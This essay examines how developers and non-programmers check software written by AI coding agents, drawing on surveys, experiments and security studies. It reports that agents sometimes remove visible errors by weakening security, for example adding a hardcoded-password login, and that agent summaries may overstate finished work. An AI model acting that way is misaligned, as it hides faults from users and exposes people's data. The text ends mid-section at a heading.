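# How people with different technical backgrounds judge software built by AI agents

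## AI software agents, the people who use them and what they can inspect

An AI software agent is a system that writes and edits computer code, runs it, and often tests and publishes it, all from instructions in ordinary language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside Replit, a website where people make and host programs. Each runs on a large language model, the same kind of AI that answers questions in ChatGPT. A plain chatbot can also write a program, but somebody must copy the code into files and run it, which an agent does itself. The software engineer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is anything that lets the model act on a computer, for example by opening a file, changing it or running a command.

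A person who cannot read code can now own a working program. Replit offers its customers this, with "No code or technical knowledge required". Such a person can see whether the program does what they asked, but it is harder for them to find out whether it also does things they did not ask for, or fails in places they did not look. How hard depends on what the agent leaves for them to inspect and how much of it they can read.

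### From a request to a published program

Replit's *Your first app*, a ten-minute tutorial, follows one request from start to finish, for a website called Gather where visitors browse workshops and reserve a place. The beginner's prompt names one outcome, lists what a visitor must be able to do, and sets success criteria that anyone can check on the screen. It also leaves login, stored data and payments for later. The agent then plans the site, creates it, starts it and checks the result, which may take a few minutes.

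According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent of this kind repeatedly gathers context, acts and checks the outcome, using each result to choose its next step. If the user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found an average of about ten actions per prompt, with some prompts leading to more than a hundred. People in those sessions made about 70% of the decisions on what to build but only about 20% of the decisions on how to build it. Software workers were the largest occupational group among them, so leaving the "how" to the agent is not just a habit of beginners.

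The edits change the source code, the text that determines what the program does, written in a programming language such as JavaScript. In Gather, some of this code controls what happens when a visitor presses the button to reserve a place. Agents commonly present their changes as a diff, a list of the lines they have added and removed. They also run commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, for example to start the website or install a library (ready-made code that other people wrote). A test is code that runs part of the program and compares the result with what should happen. A test for Gather might try to reserve a place in a full workshop and check that the reservation is refused. A passing test covers only what somebody thought to check, and the agent may have written both the program and the test.

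Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an agent as stopping when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. The agent then reports back, and the person takes over the checking. The Gather beginner opens a preview and uses it as a visitor would, browsing the list, opening a workshop, reserving a place, looking for the confirmation and shrinking the window to the width of a phone. If something is broken, Replit advises describing the symptom to the agent without trying to diagnose the cause. This is sensible advice for someone who cannot diagnose code, but it means the beginner deals with the program only through its screen.

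At this point Gather loses every reservation when the browser session ends. To keep them, it needs a database, an organised store of records that remains after the session. Once it has a database and several users, it also needs access control, the part of a program that determines who may see or change which data. Otherwise one visitor could read another's reservations. The last step is deployment, which makes the program available for other people to use with real data.

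Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so its user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that these copies do not cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. For those actions, the user relies on permission settings. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, the starting setting for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second program reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Someone who cannot read a command gains little from being asked to approve it, so automatic mode is arguably safer for them, though it removes one of the few occasions when they would have looked at what the agent was doing.

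### Who can read what

Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers*, divide the people who use agents into those with a strong technical background, those with a limited one and those with none. In practice these are professional developers, people who have taken some courses or finished small projects, and people who have never programmed. The paper argues a position and measures nothing, but the division is a useful one. Applied to the steps above, it comes out roughly like this:

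| Step | What there is to inspect | Strong background | Moderate background | No background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A task list in ordinary language | Can judge the design and notice omissions | Can judge the familiar parts | Can judge whether it matches the request |
| Edits | Source code and diff | Can read all of it, given time | Can follow short or familiar passages | Sees that files have changed |
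| Commands | A log of commands and errors | Knows what most of them do | Recognises common ones | Can only allow or refuse |
| Tests | Test code and a count of passes | Can tell what the tests leave out | Can read simple tests | Sees the count |
| Report | A summary in ordinary language | Can compare it with the diff | Can compare parts of it | Can compare it with the screen |
| Deployment | Live program, database settings, access rules | Can examine the settings and rules | Can find them but may misjudge their effect | Sees the live program |

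For the reasons in the right-hand column, Rytilahti and colleagues expect people without a technical background to treat an agent as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose workings they cannot examine. This can happen even when the agent hides nothing and the diff and command log are easy to open, because one person may be able to understand a session that another cannot. Showing a non-programmer more of the code therefore doesn't help by itself.

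The moderate group is the hardest to define. Rytilahti and colleagues mean people who can understand code and know what to ask for, but who lack the full comprehension that comes with training. Someone like this may read every line of a diff correctly and still miss how the change affects the rest of the program.

The table also leaves out domain expertise, or knowledge of the software's subject matter. An accountant who can't program may spot a wrong total that a professional developer would miss, because the accountant knows what the total should be. The table shows what people could read, which can be much more than they do read.

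### The black boxes that professionals accept

Professional developers also build on code they have never read, such as libraries, databases and operating systems, so it is fair to ask why an agent's program should worry anyone more than those do.

Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, compares using AI agents to relying on another engineering team. When he managed engineers at larger companies, another team might hand over a service for resizing images. He would read the instructions, resize a few images and start building on it, and would look at the code only if something went wrong. He calls such a service a "semi-black box". He has begun to treat agents the same way and no longer reviews every line they write, even in production software. This makes him uncomfortable because Claude Code, unlike the other team, is not accountable for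 its work and has no reputation to lose.

The outward signs of care are also no longer reliable. A hundred recorded changes, a good introduction and thorough tests used to suggest that somebody had spent a long time on a project. Willison can now produce a project with all of these in half an hour, and he cannot tell by looking, even with his own projects, whether it is as good as one that took much longer. He now values evidence of use, such as somebody having relied on the program every day for two weeks.

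Thousands of people have run a popular library on data its developers did not anticipate, and some have reported problems. That history is evidence of how well the library works. A program that an agent has just finished has had only one user, the person who asked for it. Agents have some track record, and Willison grants that Claude Code repeatedly gets straightforward jobs right. But that record comes from other programs, and he fears that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

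Libraries also decay, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Rytilahti and colleagues cite a count by Miller and colleagues, who found that within six years maintainers had abandoned 15% of 28,100 widely used packages in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript libraries. But the code is only a "semi-black box" to Willison because he can read it when the image service goes wrong. A person who cannot program must ask the agent again or find somebody who can read the code.

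### Vibe coding, citizen developers and their predecessors

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. Although he is an experienced programmer and could have read the code, he described choosing to accept every change without reading the diff, pasting error messages back to the AI without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", which he thought was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

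The term "vibe coding" has since spread to nearly any programming with AI. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, wants to reserve it for building software without looking at the code, and uses "agentic programming" for the work of programmers who let a model write all the code but review it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, define vibe coding a little more loosely, as prompting in ordinary language, evaluating the result primarily by running it, and dealing with problems more by re-prompting (asking the AI again in new words) than by systematic debugging. Their definition includes people who sometimes read the code, as many of the professionals in their survey do. Here, vibe coding means prompting an AI and judging the result mainly by running it, with little or no reading of the code. Programmers who work this way can start reading the code at any time,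 but people who cannot read code have no other way to work.

A citizen developer builds software for an organisation without being employed or trained as a programmer. People were doing this long before language models existed. In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, and office workers began to write formulas that recalculated whole budgets when one number changed. A sheet of such formulas is a program. A 2005 estimate based on US labour statistics projected that the United States would have more than 55 million such end-user programmers by 2012, compared with fewer than 3 million professionals.

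Microsoft's Visual Basic let people draw a program's windows and buttons before writing the code behind them. Low-code and no-code platforms went further by letting people assemble simple applications from ready-made components with little or no scripting. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025) places AI coding in this line and describes it as potentially more powerful, because AI can write non-trivial logic, while the older tools mostly arranged elements on a screen.

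AI agents seem comparable to spreadsheets and low-code platforms in who can make software with them, but less so in what those people can inspect. The author of a spreadsheet usually wrote the formulas and can click on a cell to see one. The user of a low-code platform chose each component from a menu of components that professionals at the platform company built. Someone who prompts an agent may have written none of the logic, and no menu limits what the program can do.

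### Who counts as a novice

Research on these groups has to sort people somehow, and the word "novice" covers at least three different things.

Fawzy and colleagues use "novice" to mean someone who reports little programming experience. They surveyed 162 vibe coders, 54 in each of three groups. Respondents chose a description of their experience rather than rating their skill: no formal training or professional experience (non-developer); tutorials, coursework or small projects (novice); or professional or academic experience of writing, maintaining or reviewing code (professional). The researchers asked this question twice, about four weeks apart, and could match the answers of 96 people. Of these, 25 classified themselves differently the second time. Seventeen of the 25 moved towards the novice group, and only one moved between non-developer and professional. A few people may have learned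 something in a month, but a quarter of them is unlikely. The distinction between non-developers and professionals therefore looks fairly reliable, but results that depend on separating novices from the other two groups need more caution.

Years of experience are another self-reported measure. *Code for All* (2026), a study of a vibe-coding competition, used them as its baseline. Its 42 student participants had programmed for an average of two years, with a range of zero to six.

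*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge directly by giving 54 computing students twelve multiple-choice questions on HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages that govern a web page's structure, appearance and behaviour. The questions tested whether students could recall the languages' rules, understand concepts, follow what a piece of code does, and write code. The scores do not depend on how modest or confident a student is, but twelve questions on web languages are a coarse and narrow measure. The choice of participants matters more. All the students had a moderate or strong technical background, and they reported 5.4 years of coding on average, so a "novice" in this study is a low scorer within that group.

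In the Anthropic study, a novice is someone unfamiliar with the task at hand. A language model read each session's transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the other way round. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust rates as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert if they state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong at month-end. The scale therefore mixes technical background with domain expertise. The study also judged success from the same transcripts, so a session in which the agent keeps correcting the user could easily look both inexpert and unsuccessful.

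The same person can fall into different categories in different studies. That accountant counts as a non-developer for Fawzy and colleagues and as an expert for Anthropic, but would have been ineligible for the study by Balepur and colleagues. A doctoral student who writes code for research but knows little JavaScript could tick the professional box in the survey and score near the bottom on the quiz.

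## What a working program reveals about hidden faults

However researchers sort the people who use agents, all of those people face the same decision in the end, which is whether to accept the program. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents has neglected their users, and they propose a way to measure how well people make this decision. They define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on an agent's output and the true verdict:

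V(H,C) = E[A(s_H, y*)]

Suppose a clinic manager who cannot program asks an agent for an app where patients can book appointments and read their own records. H is the manager and C is the coding agent. The manager tries the app and reaches a verdict, s_H, perhaps that it is ready to use. The true verdict, y*, is what somebody who knew everything about the app would conclude. A measures how well the two verdicts agree. In the simplest version, A is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. E means the average over many programs and requests, so with this simple A, V is the fraction of programs that the manager judges correctly.

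In the full formula, both verdicts depend on the agent's output and on what the user wants from it, including requirements nobody wrote down. An app that lets patients read each other's records is wrong even if the manager never told the agent to prevent this. Because the output includes the agent's intermediate work as well as the finished app, an agent could raise V by presenting its work in a form the manager can follow, even if its programs got no better. Even an agent whose programs all crashed on opening would have perfect verifiability, because nobody would misjudge them.

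### Four faults in one app

Suppose the clinic's app has four faults:

- The button for cancelling an appointment does nothing.
- The app gives every patient 20 minutes, although the clinic allows new patients 40.
- Any patient who has logged in can open another patient's record.
- Nobody has arranged backups, so a failed database would take every appointment with it.

The manager has up to five kinds of evidence, and each is good for different faults.

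| Fault | Running the app | Knowing the clinic's rules | Agent's summary | Tests | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken button | Exposes it once somebody presses the button | Adds little | May list the button as finished | Expose it if one of them cancels an appointment | Exposes it to a careful reader |
| Wrong booking rule | Produces a normal-looking booking | Exposes it, together with a trial booking | Exposes it if it includes the appointment length | Expose it if their author knew the rule | Contains the number 20, with no sign that it is wrong |
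| Open records | Looks normal with one account | Tells the manager what to try with two accounts | May mention only that login works | Expose it if one patient tries to open another's record | Exposes it to a reader who knows who may see what |
| No backups | Looks normal until data is lost | Tells the manager to ask | May leave the subject out | Expose it only if somebody tries to restore lost data | May not settle it, since the hosting service may handle backups |

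The wrong booking rule causes no error message. A new patient gets a confirmation for a 20-minute appointment, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the clinic. Fowler warns about errors like this, which users may not notice. The manager can catch it, as the accountant can spot a wrong total, if they book as a new patient and check the appointment's length.

Even people who can program find it hard to choose the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. One of the two tasks was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.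 Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Thinking of that test requires no knowledge of Python, though experience with refunds helps.

The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. Knowing that somebody tested a program is therefore of little use without knowing what they tested. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers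 chose.

### Why the open records are so hard to see

The app might show a patient's record at a web address ending in the record's number, such as 1041. If the patient changes this to 1042 and the app sends back somebody else's record, the app has checked that the patient is logged in but not that the record is theirs. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and an Australian counterpart, calls this an insecure direct object reference. It describes such faults as common and hard to prevent outside the development process, because each application has its own rules about who may see what and no ready-made library can supply them.

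A manager who logs in as a test patient and opens that patient's record sees the same thing they would see in a sound app. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), which classifies more than 100 cases that security researchers reported to companies, therefore recommends setting up two accounts with different records before testing. OWASP's web-security guidance, *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, gives the same advice. Even two accounts may not be enough if the tester only tries to read the other account's records. In the largest group of confirmed cases in the 2026 paper, the fault let users act on somebody else's data. At the clinic, one patient might be unable to open another patient's record but still able to cancel that patient's appointment.

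Automated functional tests can also miss this kind of fault. According to *AuthProbe* (2026), tools that generate such tests from a program's specification have no model of who owns which record, so they find server errors rather than leaks. When the clinic's app leaks record 1042, the request succeeds and produces no server error.

Missing access checks are hard to find by reading the code. *ABSENTIA* (2026) compares them with SQL injection, a fault that lets text typed by an attacker run as a database command. A reader or a tool can find SQL injection by tracing the text from the input box to the database. A missing access check leaves no such trail, because the fault is that the wrong person can open a record. The reader must notice that a line is absent and know that it should be there. If the clinic's receptionists may open any record but its patients only their own, a developer needs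 to know that rule to spot a missing check, and the manager needs a developer to read the code.

An app may lack backups even when none of its code is faulty. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a more general problem in which the agent leaves a step to the user, who doesn't know that the step exists. In one case, an app did make backups by copying its database into files. The agent relied on the user to keep these files out of the published code, but the user put them on a public website, exposing people's names and email addresses. A manager who is told that an app has backups may therefore still need to ask where they are stored and who can read them.

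Deng and colleagues confirmed 1,186 security flaws and traced 55.5% of them to rules that a safe program needs but that the user's request did not mention. They point out that breaking such a rule often leaves the program's visible functions unaffected.

### How much a clean demonstration is worth

One app in the collection had a login page that never checked the password. The agent had left a note in the code to add the check later, and nobody did. If the app's owner had shown it to a colleague using the correct password, the demonstration would not have revealed the fault.

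Still, a clean demonstration is some evidence about faults in parts of the program it doesn't show, because an agent that was careless with the buttons may have been careless with the records too. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how weak that evidence can be. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that 30% of apps like the clinic's let patients open each other's records. Suppose also that a demonstration succeeds 95% of the time if the app has this fault and 99% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 apps, 300 have the fault and 285 of them pass the demonstration. Of the 700 without it, 693 pass. That makes 978 clean demonstrations, 285 of them with a faulty app:

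P(fault | clean demonstration) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29

The manager's estimate should fall only from 30% to 29%, because the demonstration succeeds almost as often with the fault as without it. But if 30% of apps had a broken cancel button, and a demonstration that included pressing it missed the problem only 5% of the time, a clean demonstration would lower the probability of a broken button from 30% to about 2%.

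Now suppose that a reviewer examines the app's access rules. This reviewer catches 60% of apps with open records and raises a false alarm over 10% of the others. Out of the same 1,000 apps, the reviewer raises no alarm over 120 faulty ones and 630 sound ones. An app that passes the review therefore has a 16% probability of being faulty (120 out of 750), down from 30% before the review but still high for a clinic. If the reviewer does raise an alarm, the probability rises to 72%.

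If the manager ran ten demonstrations without a failure, and they were independent, the probability of a hidden fault would fall to about 22%. But they wouldn't be independent if the same person logged in with the same test account each time, so the probability would be higher.

A clean demonstration can also be a sign of a hidden fault. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 of the flaws in their study to repairs in which the agent removed a visible error by weakening a security control. In one app, the agent dealt with a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. If the clinic's manager complains that a patient can't open their record, the agent might "fix" this by letting every patient open every record, and the next demonstration would go smoothly. If this happens often enough, it would be more realistic to assume that demonstrations succeed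 99% of the time with the fault and 95% without it. A clean demonstration would then raise the probability of the fault slightly, to 31%.

Experimental evidence supports the arithmetic. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real security flaws into three programming tasks that described what the code should do without mentioning security. It then ran hidden tests of both function and security on the programs written by six leading agents. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, depending on the agent, but the best agent produced a program that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. A user who accepted each program because it worked would usually have accepted a security flaw too. The benchmark used tasks where professionals had already gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary apps are faulty.

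The agents did worst on the kind of rule that the clinic needs. They produced working and secure programs in 34.3% of tasks that called for careful memory handling, which is part of writing such code well, but in only 18.3% of tasks that involved access control and 0.7% of those that involved deciding which information to withhold. No specification had told the agents who could see what. An agent's own tests are unlikely to catch these faults, because *SecureVibe* (2026) found that an agent that writes working but insecure code is also less than half as likely to test for such unstated requirements.

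The reviewer's figures also show a problem with measuring verifiability as a single number. If 30% of apps are faulty, the reviewer judges 81% of apps correctly, compared with 71% for relying on the demonstration and 70% for a manager who accepts everything. But if only 2% were faulty, the manager would be right 98% of the time and the reviewer only 89%, because of false alarms. Judged by accuracy, the clinic would then do better with no check at all, although the reviewer still catches 60% of the open records and the manager catches none. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of agreement measure open. For rare and serious faults, plain accuracy is a poor measure, and it is better to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

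### How many faulty programs people accept

With the detection rate kept separate, it is easy to estimate how many faulty programs get through. If people build N programs, a fraction p of them have a certain fault, and checking catches a fraction d of those, then the expected number of faulty programs accepted is:

N × p × (1 − d)

If d is 0.2, again as an illustration, and 10% of 1,000 programs are faulty, people accept 80 of the 100 faulty programs. If agents improve until only 2% of programs are faulty, but use grows to 10,000 programs, people accept 160 of the 200 faulty ones. The number of faulty programs in use doubles even though the fault rate falls to a fifth of what it was.

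The lower risk per program and the higher total number of faulty programs matter to different people. If a clinic manager accepts an app after hearing no alarm, the chance that it has the fault is now less than 2%, down from about 8%. A regulator or an attacker, looking across all programs, finds twice as many with the fault. But ten times as many programs now do something useful, so the larger count does not by itself mean that people are worse off. To keep the number of accepted faulty programs at 80, checking would have to catch 60% of faulty programs instead of 20%.

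The growth in N is the least doubtful of these assumptions. Lovable, a service that builds apps from prompts, reported more than 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, although many of them will never have real users. Only about 11% of the AI-built web apps that Deng and colleagues collected had a working public address.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a rough idea of d. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven, and even the beginners could write simple scripts. A value of 0.2 for someone who cannot read code is a guess, and it may be too high for a fault like the open records.

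Better agents will not necessarily have a lower p. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws in their study had arisen, and gave the same work to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The flaw returned in 39.5% of runs with the weakest version, 25.7% with the middle one and 26.2% with the strongest. Newer models may well do better, but each kind of fault has its own p, and the faults that users notice and complain about will probably become rare first.

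The formula counts a broken button and an open set of medical records as one fault each. Comparing them requires multiplying each by the harm it does, which can be enormous for access faults. CISA mentions a 2019 breach at a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million personal files. It also warns that attackers use automated tools to search for access faults. They may quickly find a fault that the clinic's patients would never come across in years of ordinary use.

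The formula also treats d as fixed, but d probably falls as faults get rarer, partly because a larger share of alarms are then false. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example checks 1,000 programs, of which 10% are faulty. They raise 150 alarms, and 60 of these are real. With 10,000 programs and a fault rate of 2%, they raise 1,100 alarms, and only 120 are real. People who find that about nine alarms in ten are false may stop acting on them.

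People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. Students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51.1% on average, and a majority vote among seven students did even worse. Sorting images is very different from reviewing software, but there is weak evidence of a similar effect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before. They fixed 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly between the visible failure and the silent defect. Only six people were in that second group,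 so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

If people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer, the faults that remain as agents improve will be harder to catch. Suppose people catch 60% of faulty programs when 10% of programs are faulty, but only 30% when 2% are. They would then accept 40 faulty programs out of 1,000 at the higher fault rate, and 140 out of 10,000 at the lower rate. If they still caught 60% at the lower rate, they would accept only 80.

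## How people with strong, moderate and no technical background check the result

How many faulty programs people accept depends on how they check them. Little research compares how professional developers, people with some training, and people who have never programmed do this. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review that drew on 144 sources for its section on audiences and tasks, recorded which audience each source addressed but did not compare novices with experts. The most direct comparison is Fawzy and colleagues' survey of 162 vibe coders.

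### What the three groups report

Fawzy and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of the 665 people they screened, 386 said they vibe coded. The researchers invited 260 people and received 181 responses, then removed 13 incomplete questionnaires and six that people had finished implausibly fast. The remaining 162 respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

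The three groups, from people who had never programmed to people who write code for a living, were about equally wary of AI-generated code. They rated six statements about its quality, including that it is often fragile and that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. Every group's median answer to each statement was between 3 and 4, and no difference between groups was statistically significant (large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it).

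The groups also gave similar answers to most of the statements about checking. The table shows the median answer in each group.

| Statement about checking | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I trust it even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | No |
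| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I usually run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| After an error, I re-prompt and don't debug by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

Non-developers re-prompted more than professionals did, and they gave up more often than either of the other groups. These differences were modest, with group membership accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers about re-prompting and about 7% in answers about giving up.

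Novices did not differ significantly from professionals on any of the seven statements. A little training may be enough for someone to keep going when the code breaks, even if they don't debug as well as a professional. But membership in the novice group was also the least stable when people classified themselves twice.

The researchers also asked how often people check the code before using it. On this question, as expected, people with stronger technical backgrounds reported checking more often. About 45% of professionals said they always check, and about 45% of novices said they often do. Non-developers were more likely to report checking less often, and only their group included people who said they never check.

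This is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table, where all three groups reject the statement that they run code unchecked. One explanation is that the groups mean different things by "checking". Professionals may be thinking of reading a diff, and non-developers of clicking through the app. Non-developers also agreed as readily as professionals that they define tests or other checks when they prompt, but the two groups probably had different checks in mind. If a non-developer who "always checks" means that they always try the app, this is unlikely to reveal open patient records.

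The groups also build different things. Of the professionals, 68.5% vibe coded for work, compared with 27.8% of the non-developers, who mostly built hobby or personal projects. Someone making a quiz for a friend's birthday has less reason to check the code than someone handling customers' payments. So non-developers might check less often partly because less depends on the result.

### Background or practice?

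Fawzy and colleagues then fitted statistical models of the three behaviours that had differed between groups: re-prompting, giving up and how often people checked. Each model included a person's group, their weekly hours of vibe coding, how long they had been doing it, and their weekly hours of coding without it. With the three usage measures included, group no longer significantly predicted any of the behaviours.

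With each step up a six-level scale of time spent coding without AI, the odds of a higher answer on checking rose by about 15%, and the odds of a higher answer on re-prompting fell by about 15%. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that would double the odds for checking and more than halve them for re-prompting. People who had vibe coded for longer also re-prompted less. Nothing in the model significantly predicted giving up, although the groups had differed most on it.

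These results don't show that technical background is irrelevant. The model holds constant the hours people spend coding without vibe coding, which are a large part of having a technical background. Of the non-developers, 46% never coded this way, while about half of the professionals did so for 11 or more hours a week, so holding those hours constant removes much of the difference between the groups. The estimates are also imprecise. Compared with non-developers who had the same usage, professionals had 1.4 times the odds of a higher answer on checking, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.34.

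One possible explanation for the result is that people keep up the habit of checking by writing code themselves. If so, professionals who hand all their coding to agents might gradually check less. But a survey taken at one time can't show this, and it may instead be that careful people prefer to write more of their own code. The models also don't account for whether people were building for work or for fun.

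### The perception-action gap

Fawzy and colleagues interpret their results as a "perception-action gap", in which people at every level of experience know that AI-generated code has problems, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify it depends on experience. Because their evidence is self-reported, they present this as a hypothesis to test in studies of actual behaviour.

The evidence that people with different technical backgrounds perceive risks equally well is rather weak, because the survey measured agreement with general warnings. A non-developer can agree that AI-generated code "hides deeper problems" after reading a few news stories, without knowing what a missing access check is. Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about specific risks such as security flaws, and that shared exposure to talk about AI's limitations could explain the similar answers.

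The evidence about what people do supports a narrower gap than the name suggests. The two practices that differed significantly both begin after something has visibly gone wrong. When the clinic app's cancel button does nothing, a professional may find the cause, while a non-developer asks the agent again and perhaps gives up. When the app exposes patients' records, there is no error message to paste and no visible fault to debug. The survey is therefore better evidence of a gap in repairing visible faults than of a gap in looking for hidden ones. The main evidence for a gap in looking for hidden faults is the question about how often people check, and its meaning is uncertain.

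Fawzy and colleagues note that re-prompting may simply be efficient, and professionals do it too. It becomes a problem when the AI can't fix the fault and the user has nothing else to try. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) mentions an extreme case from Chou and colleagues' study of livestreams, in which one user pasted 31 consecutive error messages back to the AI.

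Self-reports could make the gap look wider than it is if professionals feel they ought to say they always check, or narrower if non-developers count a glance at the screen as a check. The survey is also weaker evidence about agents than about AI coding in general. Three-quarters of respondents used ChatGPT, while only 6% of the non-developers used Claude and 2% used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many of the non-developers were probably copying code out of a chatbot.

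Professionals offer another test of the idea because they have the skills that non-developers lack. If lack of skill were the only thing that kept people from checking work they know may be wrong, professionals who distrust an agent's work should check it thoroughly.

### How professionals check code

Huang and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose, and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others, recruited by emailing 4,141 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

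Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The developers kept this manageable by giving the agent a little work at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time on average.

According to the paper, the nine who reviewed everything were all working within their expertise. Three others were doing unfamiliar tasks. They let the agent lead the implementation, did not necessarily read its code, and judged the result mainly by what the program did. One of them, who had five years of experience, was building a login system and checked it by using its screens, without reviewing the code changes. Such a system can look fine on screen and still let anyone in, like the login page that never checked passwords.

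The three developers still had options that a non-developer lacks. Two refused to let the agent install certain libraries, and one used a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the developer can examine it. The thirteenth developer wrote his own code and used the agent mainly for explanations.

Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but their behavior suggests that professionals read code mostly in areas they know well and rely on running the program elsewhere. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Its conclusion is more cautious and includes the caveat that experienced developers may not always read what agents write. The developers were probably also more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The survey respondents came from AI-related projects, and only 6% of the people emailed replied.

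Professionals in another study also read much of the code but not all of it. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects they had already contributed to. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. When it changed code, they then read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. For 23% of prompts, watching the agent was their only check. They tested or debugged the program themselves on 21 of the 33 issues.

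These developers knew the code, had a researcher present and wanted a result they would be willing to submit to the project. Even so, they did not go back to the diff for about a third of the code changes. They may have seen enough while watching the agent work, but its output can scroll past quickly.

Watching live may also be a beginner's habit, since most of the developers in that study had never used a coding agent before. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who already used agents at work and rarely watched them run. They set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. The researchers suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers also took passing tests as evidence that the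 code was correct, which saved them from reading it.

Professionals who do read the code may read it very fast. In *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which four experienced programmers talked through their work. The programmers skimmed the diffs, which Sarkar and Drosos call "impressionistic scanning". They looked at how much code was added (green) and deleted (red), picked out familiar names and comments, and slowed down when something looked odd. One accepted a large number of changes within two seconds.

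This kind of reading takes expertise. One programmer checked that the code was calling the right part of another program. Another noticed that the AI was building a diagram from basic elements when a ready-made library probably existed. When one programmer's app showed a blank screen, he opened the browser's developer tools and found the error at once. A non-developer with the same blank screen could describe it to the agent but would have trouble telling whether the agent's diagnosis made sense.

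Skimming is a poor way to find faults like the open patient records, because missing code isn't highlighted in green or red. Sarkar and Drosos did not measure how many faults their programmers missed. They also chose videos with plenty of commentary, made by people performing for an audience, so quieter programmers may work differently.

### Approving what an agent does

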